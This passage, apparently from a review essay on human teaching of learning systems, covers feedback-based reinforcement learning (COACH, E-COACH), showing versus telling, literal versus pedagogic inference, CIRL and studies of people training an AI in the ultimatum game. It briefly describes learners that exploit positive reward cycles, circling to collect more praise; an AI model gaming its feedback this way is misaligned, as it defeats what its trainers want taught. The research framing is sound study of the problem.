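Ho and colleagues presented every learner as a dog or a child, so we can't tell from these results how people would teach something they knew was an AI system. People might change their approach if someone explained that the program counts points. But that may not be enough, because Ho and colleagues say that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly make the mistake of creating positive reward cycles.

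Other evidence suggests that people care about the message a punishment sends as well as the loss it imposes. In the experiments in *Punishment*, people expected a punishment that sent a message without imposing a loss on the offender to be as effective as one that imposed a loss. In some situations, they preferred the punishment without a loss.

One way to stop a machine from circling is to have it maximize only immediate feedback, so it can't plan a detour to collect more praise later. But Ho and colleagues point out that this also stops it from using what it has learned to plan future actions. They consider learners that interpret feedback as a signal more promising.

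### Feedback that depends on how well the learner is doing

Teachers often judge the same action differently depending on the student's skill. A piano teacher may praise a beginner for getting through a piece with three mistakes and frown at an advanced student who does the same. A simple message reader misses this because it treats an action as either right or wrong, whoever does it.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with another virtual dog. People had to train it to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a long way round, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog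 took the long way round.

The researchers compared people's feedback on the first step of that third round, which was the same in all three groups. On a scale from −50 to 50, the feedback averaged 9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for dogs that had been alright and −10.8 for dogs that had been good. People praised the step when it was an improvement and otherwise tended to criticise it. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant.

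Reinforcement learning already has a measure of improvement, called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it acts as usual from the start. Suppose crossing the green squares earns 0, the long way round earns 6 and the shortest permitted route earns 10. The long way then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, but −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest permitted route.

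The advantage also explains why a teacher might praise less as a learner improves. If a dog takes the best route half the time and the long way otherwise, it averages 8, so the best route has an advantage of 2. Once it takes the best route 90% of the time, that advantage falls to 0.4.

The formula only approximates what people do. It gives exactly zero for an alright dog that repeats its usual route, yet people criticised that dog. It also gives zero for a correct step by a dog that always gets it right, but people in the experiment by Ho and colleagues were still praising such a dog after a week.

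MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm around this idea and called it COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates whether each result was better or worse than expected. COACH uses the person's feedback in place of the critic:

change in settings = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The learner's settings determine π(s, a), the probability that it takes action a in situation s. Changing the settings in the direction ∇π(s, a) makes that action more likely. Positive feedback f moves them in that direction, negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves them unchanged. The learning rate α controls the size of the change. Dividing by π(s, a) makes the change larger for rare actions, which makes up for how seldom the learner tries them.

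TAMER, an algorithm that predates COACH, treats feedback as a fixed estimate of how good an action is. If a trainer stops praising an action because the robot has mastered it, TAMER may lower its estimate and unlearn the action, whereas COACH leaves the behaviour unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot that made a new decision every 33 milliseconds. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so COACH applies their feedback to slightly earlier actions.

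In early work, Thomaz and Breazeal found that people also used rewards to guide a robot's future actions. An algorithm that matches each reward to an earlier action would credit these rewards to the wrong action.

These are early results from small tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw images in the video game Minecraft. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that the original version can settle on worse behaviour than it should, because it gives the same weight to the first step of a task and the tenth even when the task calls for later rewards to count for less.

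Shah and colleagues corrected this in a version called E-COACH, which multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They proved that E-COACH converges whether people report the immediate reward, say whether an action was correct, or report its advantage. It converges to behaviour that small changes would not improve, which may not be the best possible behaviour. The proof assumes that the person gives feedback consistently.

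The proof for feedback on whether an action was correct also assumes that a learner that always acts correctly earns 1 point at every step forever. This fails in the garden example, where going indoors ends the session. If the owner gives 1 point for each correct step and 0 for each wrong one, going straight indoors is worth 2.71 at γ = 0.9, while circling forever is worth 7.01. E-COACH adjusts its behaviour to increase this total, so the reward cycle returns.

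### Showing and telling

A teacher can praise a learner only after it does something. The teacher can also use words to describe situations the learner has never met, but only if both understand the words the same way.

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared words with demonstrations in a game where a learner had eight seconds per round to collect objects. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its colour and shape. The learner could see the objects but not their points. After each round, a teacher who could see the points either sent chat messages or played the same round while the learner watched.

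Some teachers saw only the points, while others could also see the colours and shapes. The table gives the average final scores, out of a possible 186, for the 164 pairs in the analysis.

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw points, colours and shapes | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone without seeing the points also averaged 59, so chat from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes was no better than having no teacher. These teachers couldn't say "pink circles are good", so they wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help on the next board. Demonstrations still worked because the learner could see the colours and shapes of whatever the teacher collected.

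Learners who watched demonstrations were better than those taught by chat at picking up the general rule that circles were valuable. Only learners whose chat teachers could see everything learned how much more valuable circles of one particular colour were.

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) studied this difference using rules that ranged from simple ones, such as "all blue objects are good", to harder ones, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good". Among 208 pairs, learners taught with words understood the rules better than those taught by demonstration, and the gap grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, teaching with words again suffered badly when the colours and shapes were hidden from the teacher, but teaching by demonstration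 did not.

This matters for AI because a person and a machine may not perceive the same things. A robot's camera might pick up details that its owner can't see, or miss the feature she is talking about. But all the learners in these experiments were people, and they couldn't ask questions. A system that could ask "which circles do you mean?" might recover much of what the teachers failed to explain.

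The best wording may also depend on where the learner will use the lesson. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) compares instructions, such as "turn left", with descriptions, such as "pink circles are valuable". In simulations, instructions worked best when the speaker knew what situation the learner would face, and descriptions when the learner might face many. Nobody had yet checked this model against what people say.

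### How well untrained people teach

People are often good at choosing examples to teach other people, at least when the idea is simple. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) contrasts this with people's failure to teach simple reinforcement learners to follow a trail across nine squares. It notes that the usual models of teaching assume an ideal learner, and that neither people nor these algorithms learn ideally.

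People also don't always adjust a demonstration to make it more informative. In the second experiment by Sumers and colleagues, 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round. In the 2020 game, the teacher's score didn't count, so teachers could have picked up a bad object to show what it was worth, but most still played as well as they could. People did make detours in the coloured-tile game, and the difference is probably that collecting the best objects, unlike taking the shortest route across the tiles, already revealed a lot about the rule.

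Teachers may also find it hard to tell when they are teaching badly. With the harder rules, people who taught by demonstration found the game easy, but their learners found it difficult. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with the improving dog, participants rated their own training at 5.48 out of 7 on average, although the dog followed a script that their feedback did not affect.

If people can't judge their own teaching, telling them to teach well may not help much. They may need to see what the learner has understood. Even that has limits, since people who watched a dog walk in circles to earn praise kept praising it. Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour, then using words to correct specific mistakes. Their experiments didn't test this combination, because each teacher could use only one method.

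## How a learner should read someone who may be teaching

People vary in how much and how well they teach, and the learner has to decide how to interpret them. It can read behaviour literally, as if the person were only doing the task, or pedagogically, as if she had chosen her actions to teach the learner. The same action can justify quite different conclusions under the two readings.

### Two readings of an avoided tile

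Literal and pedagogic readers both use Bayes' rule and differ only in the likelihood, P(action | reward), which is how probable the action would be under each candidate reward function. A literal reader takes the likelihood from a model of somebody doing the task, such as the Boltzmann rule, while a pedagogic reader uses a model of somebody teaching, such as the showing formula of Ho and colleagues.

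Suppose a learner sees a person walk past an orange tile and wants to know whether orange is dangerous. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| | Chance of avoiding a safe orange tile | Chance of avoiding a dangerous orange tile |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody doing the task | 50% | 95% |
| Somebody teaching | 10% | 95% |

A teacher usually detours to step on a safe tile, because that shows the learner it is safe, while someone who is just doing the task steps on it only if it is on her route.

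The learner starts at even odds that the tile is dangerous. After seeing the person avoid it, a literal reader puts the probability of danger at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or 0.66. A pedagogic reader puts it at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or 0.90, because a teacher who knew the tile was safe would probably have stepped on it. If the person steps on the tile instead, the two readers nearly agree, with the literal reader putting the probability that it is safe at 0.91 and the pedagogic reader at 0.95.

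Suppose each reader is wrong about the person, and the tile is safe. The pedagogic reader is watching someone who is only doing the task. She walks past the tile half the time, and when she does, the reader becomes 90% sure that it is dangerous. The literal reader is watching a teacher, who steps on the tile nine times in ten. When she does, the reader becomes 91% sure that the tile is safe, but it would have been 95% sure if it had known she was teaching.

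The literal reader loses more when the tile is dangerous. It gives a 0.66 probability that orange is dangerous, when the teacher's behaviour would have justified 0.90. It correctly thinks danger is more likely than not, but it might still take a risk on orange that a better-informed learner would avoid.

### A game with a shared payoff

In the tile example, the person behaves in a fixed way and the learner interprets it. In practice, each may adjust to the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2016 as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a robot act in the same world. Only the person knows θ, the number or set of numbers that fixes the reward function, but both players receive the person's reward. A robot that learns that somebody wants coffee in the morning should therefore help her get it, rather than trying to get coffee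 for itself.

The person and the robot both do worse when the robot is ignorant, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules require neither.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the robot's best response to a person who demonstrates the behaviour that would be best if she were alone. But demonstrating that behaviour is generally not her best response to a robot that uses IRL. In the earlier paperclip example, a woman who slightly preferred staples did better by making one of each item. That choice leads to 51 of each, worth 51 to her whatever θ is. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). She should therefore switch to one of each once θ passes 41/92 (about 0.446), and to two paperclips once it passes 51/92 (about 0.554).

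If she makes one of each, a literal robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, while a robot that expects her to follow this rule concludes only that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. So a pedagogic reading can be more accurate than a literal one because it is less precise. The robot still does best by making 50 of each, so neither player has a reason to change.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations on a map where some areas were worth more than others. The "expert" demonstrator went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The "instructive" demonstrator gave up some reward to visit both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after instructive demonstrations, even though it read them literally. It learned best when it expected the person to be moderately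 reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't tell apart the many reward functions that make the same path best.

These demonstrators were simulated and knew how the robot would learn. The best joint strategy in CIRL requires even more, because the two players must be able to agree in advance on how they will behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed strategy.

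### When the robot expects to be taught

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for a solution that suits people who make mistakes. They call the person pedagogic and the robot pragmatic, a term from the study of language. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a friend who says she ate some of the pizza implies that some is left, because otherwise she would have said she ate it all.

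The solution has two main equations, given here without the terms for the state of the world and the robot's own move:

P(action | θ, b) ∝ exp(β · Q(action, b; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(action | θ, b) · b(θ)

Here b is what the robot believes about θ before the person acts, and b′ is what it believes afterwards. Q is the total reward the pair can expect if she takes the action. The first equation is the Boltzmann rule, except that she now scores an action partly by how it will change the robot's beliefs. The second is Bayes' rule, with the robot accounting for how she chooses.

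The equations are circular because her choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, and at each step they find a fixed point, meaning a way of choosing and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other.

In one test in a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits when she could have added spinach. A pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad, and knew the robot was unsure, would have added the spinach, so it concludes that she wants soup. A literal robot that sees the same moves never works this out.

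Fisac and colleagues then ran a version with four recipes, in which the robot started with no information about which one the person wanted. The table gives the chance that the pair cooked the right meal.

| How reliable the simulated person was | Person ignores the robot's beliefs, robot reads literally | Person teaches, robot reads pragmatically |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
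| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but each row changes both players at once, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the robot's interpretation. The table also leaves out the mismatched pairs, such as a pragmatic robot working with a person who isn't teaching.

Even two willing partners can misunderstand each other, because more than one convention may work. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. The person could press blue to get the blue object or blue to get the red one, and either works if both expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious pairing of matching colors, and the robot would need to settle on the same one.

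Computing these solutions was also slow. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person and a robot who can each add one of three ingredients or do nothing. The older method combines each of the robot's four actions with every possible rule linking the person's recipe to her next action. With two recipes, that gives 4² × 4 = 64 options at each step, and with ten recipes it gives more than four million. Malik and colleagues work out the person's response directly from the robot's plan, so only the robot's four actions remain. Their method also allows for people who make mistakes. In its solutions, the person deliberately takes some worse actions because they signal her recipe more clearly, and the robot helps her more by interpreting them as signals.

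### Which mistake costs more

All of this helps only if the person really is teaching. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake does more harm: reading an ordinary actor as a teacher, or reading a teacher as an ordinary actor. They proved a ranking that holds in any game where the person and the learner share a payoff, written here as U(person, reader):

U(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pedagogic)

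A learner that takes a teacher's actions literally therefore always does at least as well as a learner that assumes it is being taught by someone who is only doing the task.

The proof takes one step for each inequality. The pedagogic reader is by definition the best possible reader of a teacher, so replacing it with a literal reader can't improve the result. The teacher gets at least as good a result from a literal reader as she would by doing the task. The literal reader is by definition the best possible reader of someone doing the task, so replacing it with a pedagogic reader can't improve the result either.

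The proof assumes that the learner responds perfectly to the type of person it expects. It assumes less about the person, who may teach badly as long as a learner that reads her literally does no worse than if she hadn't tried to teach. That condition could fail if a robot took a teacher's loops on orange tiles as a sign that she liked orange. The proof also doesn't cover people who gain when the learner gets things wrong, since they don't share the learner's payoff.

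The tile example follows the ranking. The table shows the average squared gap between the probability of danger each reader gave and the truth, which is 1 for a dangerous tile and 0 for a safe one. Lower scores are better, and a reader that always answered 50% would score 0.250.

| | Person is doing the task | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reader | 0.187 | 0.102 |
| Pedagogic reader | 0.232 | 0.069 |

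With somebody who is only doing the task, the pedagogic reader does little better than one that ignores her completely.

The theorem compares pairs with different people in them, but a designer can choose only the reader. Choosing the literal reader for someone who is teaching adds 0.033 to the error, and choosing the pedagogic reader for someone who is doing the task adds 0.046. The theorem guarantees that neither mismatch reduces the error, but it doesn't establish which adds more. With these numbers, the pedagogic reader is better on average if more than about 58% of people are teaching. The theorem does imply that the literal reader has the better worst case. That is a good reason to choose it when we know nothing about the people involved, and a weaker one when we know that most of them are teaching.

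### When a literal robot can't be corrected

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) challenges the case for literal robots. It describes a task in which a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what she wants.

A person and then a robot each add one block to a stack of two. Putting both new blocks at the side makes a wide shape, while putting one at the side and one on top, in either order, makes a tall one. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives that a probability of only 20%. She puts her block at the side, the only move that allows the wide shape. Someone who wanted the tall shape would also have done this half the time, so the robot raises the probability of the wide shape to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. That is still below a half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top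 instead, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also completes the tall shape.

The paper calls this limit an "inference ceiling". When two goals are possible and her move is among the best for both, a literal robot that expects perfect play gives her true goal a probability of:

m · b / (m · b + k · b′)

Here b and b′ are the starting probabilities of the true goal and the rival goal. The true goal has k equally good moves and the rival has m. In the example k is 1 and m is 2, which again gives one third. Expecting the person to be more rational can't raise the probability further, because her move was already perfectly rational under both goals.

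A pragmatic robot also reasons that somebody who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top, which a literal robot couldn't misunderstand. So a block at the side must mean the wide shape. Both moves are equally good for building the tall shape, so she would lose nothing by choosing the clear one. The paper proves that if every goal has its own clear signal that doesn't hinder the task, one round of such reasoning is enough to reach the best joint strategy.

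The paper also replies to Milli and Dragan, arguing that a pragmatic robot gives a person more control because it responds more to what she does, whether or not its model of her is accurate. We can check this by calculating how often the pair would build the right shape if 20% of people wanted the wide one and nobody made mistakes.

| | Person ignores the robot | Person allows for the robot |
|---|---|---|
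| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

These numbers also match Milli and Dragan's ranking, so the two papers don't contradict each other. With the pragmatic robot, anybody who wants the wide shape gets it, even without thinking about the robot. But people who want the tall shape and happen to put their block at the side do worse. The robots do equally well on average if half the people take the robot into account.

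The averages don't show that people can learn. Someone who gets the wrong shape from a pragmatic robot can put her block on top next time, but someone who wants the wide shape from the literal robot can't get it, however well she understands how the robot works. This is the best argument for pragmatic reading. It is strongest when the same person uses a robot repeatedly, and much weaker when a system learns once from a stranger's recorded behaviour.

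The signal also depends on people choosing carefully. The paper's formulas show how much, assuming the person expects a fairly unreliable robot (β = 1). If she chooses more carefully (her own β is 5), a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape from 20% to about 71%. If she chooses less carefully (her own β is 1), the probability rises only to about 31%, and the robot still builds the tall shape. The paper tested its method only in simulation.

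### Tests on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on demonstrations from the coloured-tile game, in which Ho and colleagues had asked some people to do the task and others to show how to do it. For each demonstration, a literal robot and a pedagogic robot guessed which of the eight reward functions was true.

The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the people who were teaching. Although that difference wasn't statistically significant, the theory predicts the opposite, and the pedagogic robot did do better when simulated teachers gave the demonstrations. Its model of teaching came from earlier work by Ho and colleagues, with settings chosen to match these same people,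 which should have given it an advantage.

One possible explanation is that people who are asked to teach don't always do so. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group. In the other group, the literal model fit better for 89.7%. When Milli and Dragan simulated a teaching group in which only 70% of people followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

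They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and doing from one move to the next. The single setting that best fitted the whole group had people teaching on half their moves, and the pedagogic robot was still 97% accurate with simulated people who behaved this way. When each simulated person instead had the setting that best fitted a real participant, accuracy fell to 90%. These individual settings tended to cluster towards always teaching or always doing, so a setting of one half describes few people well.

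This can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot copes better with those differences.

Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still lead to worse conclusions about what they want. Suppose a learner has records of nine walks. Three are by people who knew that a tile was safe, and they went left twice and took the middle path once. The other six are by people who knew it was dangerous, and they took the middle path twice and went right four times.

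Model A matches these proportions exactly. Model B is the same except that it swaps the proportions for the middle and right-hand paths when the tile is dangerous. Model A makes the nine walks four times as probable as Model B does, so it is clearly better at predicting behaviour. But a learner who starts at even odds and uses each path to infer whether the tile is dangerous does slightly better with Model B. Under both models, the left and right paths show for certain whether it is. For the three middle paths, Model A leaves the learner at 50%, while Model B gives a two-thirds probability of danger, and the tile was dangerous on two of those three walks. Across all nine walks, the learner assigns the correct answers a joint probability of 0.148 with Model B and 0.125 with Model A.

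Model B does better here because its error cancels out another. The learner assumed that safe and dangerous tiles were equally common, but six of the nine walks involved a dangerous tile. If the learner had started with the right proportions, Model A would have done better. A real learner has many assumptions that are slightly wrong, so improving one of them doesn't guarantee better conclusions.

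This is a single data set from a small game in which extra steps were free, so it can't show that literal reading is always better, but it shows that even a good psychological model of teaching may not be good enough for a learner to rely on.

### What human observers do

People face the same choice of interpretation when they watch each other. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 paths from the coloured-tile game to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous. The researchers told only some of these observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Ho and colleagues first reported this experiment in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*.

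Observers learned more from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. Showing raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of about 1.5 (logistic coefficient 0.40), and telling observers that the behaviour was communicative raised them by a factor of about 1.14 (coefficient 0.13). These factors apply to the odds, not to the percentage correct. If observers started at 75% correct, for example, showing would bring them to about 82%, and the instruction alone to about 77%.

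So the demonstrator's behaviour improved observers' accuracy much more than what the researchers told them about it. But the instruction raised their confidence ratings about as much as showing did (3.57 points against 3.34). This is some evidence that people can also become too sure of themselves when they think somebody is teaching them.

If observers read a demonstration the way the pedagogic reader does in the tile example, the instruction should have misled those who were watching someone just do the task. Ho and colleagues found no sign of this, since the instruction's effect did not differ significantly between the two types of demonstration, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

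In a second experiment, 320 people watched demonstrations from the game with jumper tiles and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The odds of a correct answer more than doubled when the demonstrator was trying to show them, but telling observers that their partner was trying to show them something had no effect (a coefficient of −0.01). Ho and colleagues suggest that with only two possible answers, interpreting the demonstrations as teaching could add little.

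Both experiments probably understate how much interpretation matters. The observers who weren't told that somebody was teaching could still have guessed it from the movements, but a robot that interprets movements literally would not.

### A learner that isn't sure

A learner doesn't have to commit to either reading. If it thinks there is a probability q that the person is teaching, it can mix the two likelihoods:

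P(action | reward) = q · P_teaching(action | reward) + (1 − q) · P_doing(action | reward)

With q at one half, the chance that the person avoids a safe orange tile is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 30%. If she avoids the tile, the probability of danger is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 0.76, between the literal reader's 0.66 and the pedagogic reader's 0.90. The average squared error is 0.195 when the person is doing the task and 0.080 when she is teaching. Each error is close to that of the reader with the right assumption. When half the people are teaching and half are doing the task, this reader has a lower average error than either of the simpler readers.

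The learner can also update q as it watches. Suppose the person has already stepped on two other colours, each as likely to be safe as orange. Teachers do this more often, so the probability that she is teaching rises from 50% to about 75%. If she then avoids orange, the learner should put the probability that orange is dangerous at about 83%. If she had avoided the other two colours as well, she would look less like a teacher, and that probability would be about 72%.

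Ho and colleagues built an observer that infers both the facts about the game and whether the demonstrator means to inform. Without being told who was teaching, it assigned a higher probability of communicating to people in the Show group than to people in the Do group, by an average of 0.09 in the coloured-tile game and 0.17 in the jumper game. A person's movements alone are therefore some evidence of whether they are teaching, but not strong evidence.

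People also use other cues to tell whether someone is teaching. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult tidied up in front of four-year-olds and put a block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Afterwards, the children explored similar blocks and tried to pick up paperclips with them. They spent longer doing this if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had placed the block deliberately without speaking to them or had seemed to drop it by accident. A robot could use the same kind of cue, or ask the person whether they are teaching.

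Choosing a starting value for q is harder, because teaching and danger can look alike in the data. People will avoid 62.5% of tiles if half the people are teaching and half the tiles are safe, but also if nobody is teaching and 72% of the tiles are safe. More data of the same kind won't help, since both explanations predict the same percentage.

Researchers can separate these explanations by watching people who have been told that a tile is safe. If these people avoid it 50% of the time, nobody is teaching, and if they avoid it 10% of the time, everybody is. A rate of 30% would mean that half of the behaviour is teaching, but researchers would need to watch each person repeatedly to learn whether half the people teach all the time or everybody teaches half the time. With ten safe tiles, some people would avoid about one and others about five in the first case, while everybody would avoid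 about three in the second. The two mixtures that Milli and Dragan fitted differ in this way, and they could compare them only because Ho and colleagues had told participants which colours were safe.

A robot might also create more revealing situations. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that a robot steer a person towards points where her next move would depend on her goal, so that the move reveals the goal. The same idea could help to identify teaching. Everybody will step on a safe tile directly on the shortest route, so that step reveals nothing, but only somebody with something to show has a reason to visit a safe tile two steps off the route.

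Milli and Dragan gave their pedagogic robot the mixture model, which predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than either simple model, but the robot's guesses about the reward function from real demonstrations didn't improve. They suggest instead building robots that are easier to teach. A simple literal robot may have an advantage here, because a person who can predict its conclusions is more likely to teach it well.

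## How choices and ratings change when people know they will train a model

Someone who demonstrates a task can add a detour or slow down to make a point. Someone who only picks one of two options has less room to teach, but she may still pick differently because she knows a model will learn from her answer. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, of Washington University in St. Louis, have studied this with a game about splitting money. (Chien-Ju Ho is not the Ho who led the experiments with coloured tiles.)

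### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other (the responder) either accepts the split or refuses it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real responders often refuse offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent theory is that unfair offers make people angry, so they give up money to punish the proposer.

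Refusing low offers can also teach a proposer to offer more. Suppose an AI splits $10 with people, learns how often they accept each offer, and tries to keep as much as it can. If people always accept $5, an even split earns the AI $5. An offer of $2 earns it $8 when accepted, so offering $2 earns more on average than an even split if people accept more than 62.5% of the time. The average is $6.40 at 80% acceptance and $4 at 50%. A responder who wants the AI to make even splits therefore has a reason to refuse $2 more often than she otherwise would.

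*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people change their choices when they know they will train an AI. For the first experiment, the researchers analysed the choices of 213 people from Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and reminded them in every round with a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 participants saw no mention of training.

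People who believed they were training an AI accepted unfair offers less often than the control group did, but accepted fair offers about as often. The gap for unfair offers, estimated from the reported test statistic, is a modest 0.36 or so standard deviations. If acceptance rates followed a bell curve, a random person from the training group would accept fewer unfair offers than a random person from the control group about 60% of the time.

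The refusals cost people very little. The bonus was 5% of a player's winnings from one random round, so refusing a $2 offer cost 10 cents if that round counted, or less than half a cent on average. The bonus rate would rise to 15% in the later session, where an offer of $5 instead of $2 would be worth an extra 45 cents. A selfish player could therefore have refused low offers to earn more later.

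The second experiment tested this explanation. The researchers told 127 people that they would later face the AI they were training and 107 people that only others would face it. A control group of 101 people heard nothing about training. Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, so people changed their choices even when they would never face the AI themselves. The two training groups did not differ significantly, and a difference of more than about 0.3 standard deviations between them is unlikely given the data.

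Both training groups also turned down more $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair. This didn't happen in the first experiment, so the size of the shift and the offers it affects may vary between samples, even with almost the same instructions.

### What the extra refusals could mean

Self-interest could still explain some of the second result. People who trained an AI for others may have hoped that others were doing the same for them. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing this by running the study without a later session, so that nobody could return the favour.

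The training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the control group didn't, so a feeling of being watched could explain some of the refusals. The picture can't distort the comparison between the two training groups, since both saw it, but the main finding comes from comparing them with the control group.

The researchers also didn't tell people how the AI would learn. As Treiman and colleagues point out, it could have learned to maximise its own winnings, to minimise the participant's winnings or to make fair offers. People's guesses about this affect what a refusal means. Suppose someone refuses a $3 offer that she would normally accept. If she expects the AI to learn what people consider fair, her refusal may be pedagogic, an honest signal that she thinks $3 is unfair. If she expects it to learn the lowest offer she will take, her refusal is strategic, because she is misleading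 it to get a better deal. The two refusals look identical in the data.

Either way, a model that takes her choices at face value would be wrong about what she accepts in everyday life. If a company trained an assistant on these choices to accept or refuse offers for her, the assistant would turn down money she would usually take.

People tend to accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so larger payments might shrink the effect. The game also has an unusually clear standard of fairness, since almost everybody recognises an even split as fair. Treiman and colleagues contrast this with allocating donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give waiting time, age and urgency. People trying to make an AI fair at that task might train it towards different choices.

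### A shift that outlasted the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies with the ultimatum game. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the researchers' university, WashU. People again changed their responses to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit directly.

The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that this time their responses would not train an AI. People who had trained one in the first session kept behaving the way they had while training it. Treiman and colleagues conclude that this behaviour had become a habit.

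A wish to influence the AI can't easily explain what people did in the second session, because there was no longer anything to train. They may have acted out of habit or a wish to be consistent, or the first session may have changed which offers they considered fair. Some may not have believed that the training had stopped.

Whatever the reason, the result makes it harder to measure how much people change their behaviour for a learner. The obvious method is to compare the same person's choices with and without training. If the training comes first, its effects may carry over into her later choices, and researchers would wrongly conclude that knowing about the learner made little difference. A developer could make a similar mistake by checking a trained model against people's later behaviour. The model might predict that behaviour well because training it had changed the people, even if it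 had never learned what they originally preferred.

It is also unclear how much participants were thinking about the AI, since the researchers did not ask about their motives. In WashU's news release about the study, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, the instructions made people pay more attention to fairness, and they refused the offers without considering what the AI would learn.

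### When accepting would have paid more

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this by changing the AI's role. Participants still responded to offers, but now they were training an AI that would, in a later session, respond to proposals made either by them or by other participants.

This is the opposite of what a selfish player should teach the AI. Suppose she is offered $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she earns $2 now, and an AI that learns to accept $2 will let her keep $8 when she is the proposer, for a total of $10. If she refuses, she earns nothing now and may have to offer the AI $5 later, which would leave her with $5 in total.

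Participants in the three experiments rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The result is strong evidence against the idea that people work out which lesson would earn them the most and then teach it. In the 2023 experiments, refusing unfair offers could serve both fairness and a person's later earnings, but in these three experiments the two goals conflicted.

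It is weaker evidence that people acted without thinking. Someone who believes that an AI should never put up with unfair treatment could refuse after careful thought, knowing what it would cost her. People also refuse unfair offers in ordinary ultimatum games, so a refusal in this experiment doesn't by itself show that the person was trying to teach the AI.

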